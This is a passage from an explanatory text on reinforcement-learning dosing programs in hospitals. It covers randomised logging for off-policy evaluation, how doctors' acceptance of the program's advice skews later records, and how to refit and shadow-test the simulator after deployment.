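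These limits make the data much easier to use for off-policy evaluation. The program can store the exact probability of every choice, so nobody has to estimate it later. Hidden factors cannot have influenced the choice, because the program chose at random. With a minimum probability of 0.2, the importance weight on a single decision cannot exceed 5.

If a doctor had ruled out all but two doses for a patient, the program could choose the one it favours up to 80% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 such decisions would add about 200 records of the other dose. But at least one decision in five would go to the option that looks worse, which would often be unacceptable for a vasopressor. Treatments that doctors rule out would still be missing from the records.

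### Refitting the simulator after deployment

Once doctors start following a program's advice, the hospital's records change. Suppose doctors used to give dose A to 600 of every 1,000 similar patients and dose B to the other 400. If the program recommends A for all of them and doctors accept 98.9% of its recommendations, as they did in the insulin trial, only about 11 of the next 1,000 patients will receive B. If a new drug later makes B the better choice, the records will contain very little evidence of it.

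Those 11 patients will also be unusual, because a doctor had some reason to override the program. If doctors mainly choose B for patients who look especially ill, a simulator fitted to the new records may overestimate how dangerous B is.

The new data are still valuable because they show what happens in the states that the policy leads to, where the old simulator may have had few records. If the policy favoured a dose because of an error in the simulator, results from real patients can correct that error. Equipment, drugs and the mix of patients also change, so the simulator will gradually become less accurate unless researchers refit it. They can watch for this by tracking, among new patients, its prediction error and the share of decisions that the existing data cover poorly.

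For refitting, the hospital has to store the dose the patient received, the program's recommendation, any change the filter made, whether the doctor saw the advice before deciding, and the reason for any override. Without this information, a training method like RL-DITR's, which rewards closeness to clinicians' doses, would treat the program's own earlier advice as independent medical judgement, and each new version would reinforce the mistakes of the last.

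A refitted policy may recommend different doses from the one that passed the trial, so the hospital should first run it without using its recommendations in patient care and compare its doses with those of the trial version. Doctors can review the cases where the doses differ before deciding whether the new version needs another pilot or a new trial.
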